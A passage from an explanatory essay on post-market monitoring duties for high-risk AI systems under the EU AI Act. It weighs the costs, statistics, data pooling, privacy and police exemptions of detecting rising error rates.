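If the second provider found only one of the ten failures that its users noticed, the same calculation gives 4 / 0.1 = 40. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It underestimates the total if users and providers tend to notice the same dramatic failures, and ten reports are too few for a precise estimate. Even so, a regulator that received both sets of reports could tell a safe system from one that nobody was checking. The AI Act's separate duties for users and providers could supply these reports, provided users also report failures less severe than a serious incident.

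### The case for and against stricter duties

The best argument for stricter duties is that the people harmed by a failing system are often not the ones who pay for monitoring. A rejected job applicant can't check a CV filter's error rate, and the employer may never learn that it turned down a good candidate. Participants in NIST's workshops also said that competitive pressure to release products quickly is difficult to balance with oversight. If every company has to monitor its systems, a careful one doesn't lose business to a rival that saves money by skipping it.

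Waiting for perfect methods would also remove a reason to develop them. Banks developed much of their practice around SR 11-7, even though it was only guidance. A firm date and a published template could encourage similar development for the EU's high-risk systems, but each postponement reduces the pressure to do that work.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments allowed more time without fixing this. Rules can also go out of date. Rao and colleagues quote a warning from Manheim and colleagues that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. A company required to follow an obsolete method would pay for it and still miss new kinds of failure.

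Monitoring costs small organisations more per decision, because the number of labels needed to detect a given change hardly depends on how many cases a model handles. If each label takes $20 of an expert's time, 1,000 labels cost $20,000. That is 2 cents per decision for a bank that makes a million a year, but $4 for a clinic that makes 5,000. Strict duties could lead the clinic to give up a useful system, which might leave its patients worse off than if it had kept the system with imperfect monitoring. The $30 billion threshold in the banking guidance spares small banks much of this burden, but a bad credit model can harm their customers just as much.

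Providers could spread the work of labelling by pooling data from many customers. If 200 clinics each label five cases a year, the provider gets its 1,000 labels. But if the error rate then doubles from 5% to 10% at one clinic, the pooled rate rises only to 5.025%, a change too small to detect with 1,000 labels. Pooling is a good way to detect a faulty update that reaches every clinic, but it can't replace local checks for changes in a clinic's own patients.

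It also requires clinics to send records to the provider, which raises privacy concerns. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Removing names may not be enough, since the time and details of an incident can identify the person involved. Grouping the data protects people better but hides the unusual cases that investigators most need. Anthropic faced the same conflict in 2025, when its privacy rules slowed its search for the faults in Claude.

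The original Article 72 exempted the operational data of police forces. Police have good reasons to keep investigations secret, but the exemption means a provider learns least about its system in a setting where an error can lead to a wrongful arrest. Police forces could run the provider's tests themselves and return only error counts, as hospitals could with patients' records. When errors are rare, even a count might identify someone, so an independent inspector with access to the records would be safer.

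The arguments about cost and obsolete methods apply mostly to rules that prescribe a particular technique. A regulator could instead require each provider to state how large a decline its monitoring can detect, how quickly and with what probability, and who will act on an alarm. The company with quarterly checks would declare that it detects a doubling of a 5% error rate in about eight weeks on average. An inspector could test that claim by secretly replacing some of the model's answers with wrong ones in a copy of the monitoring data and measuring how long the alarm takes.
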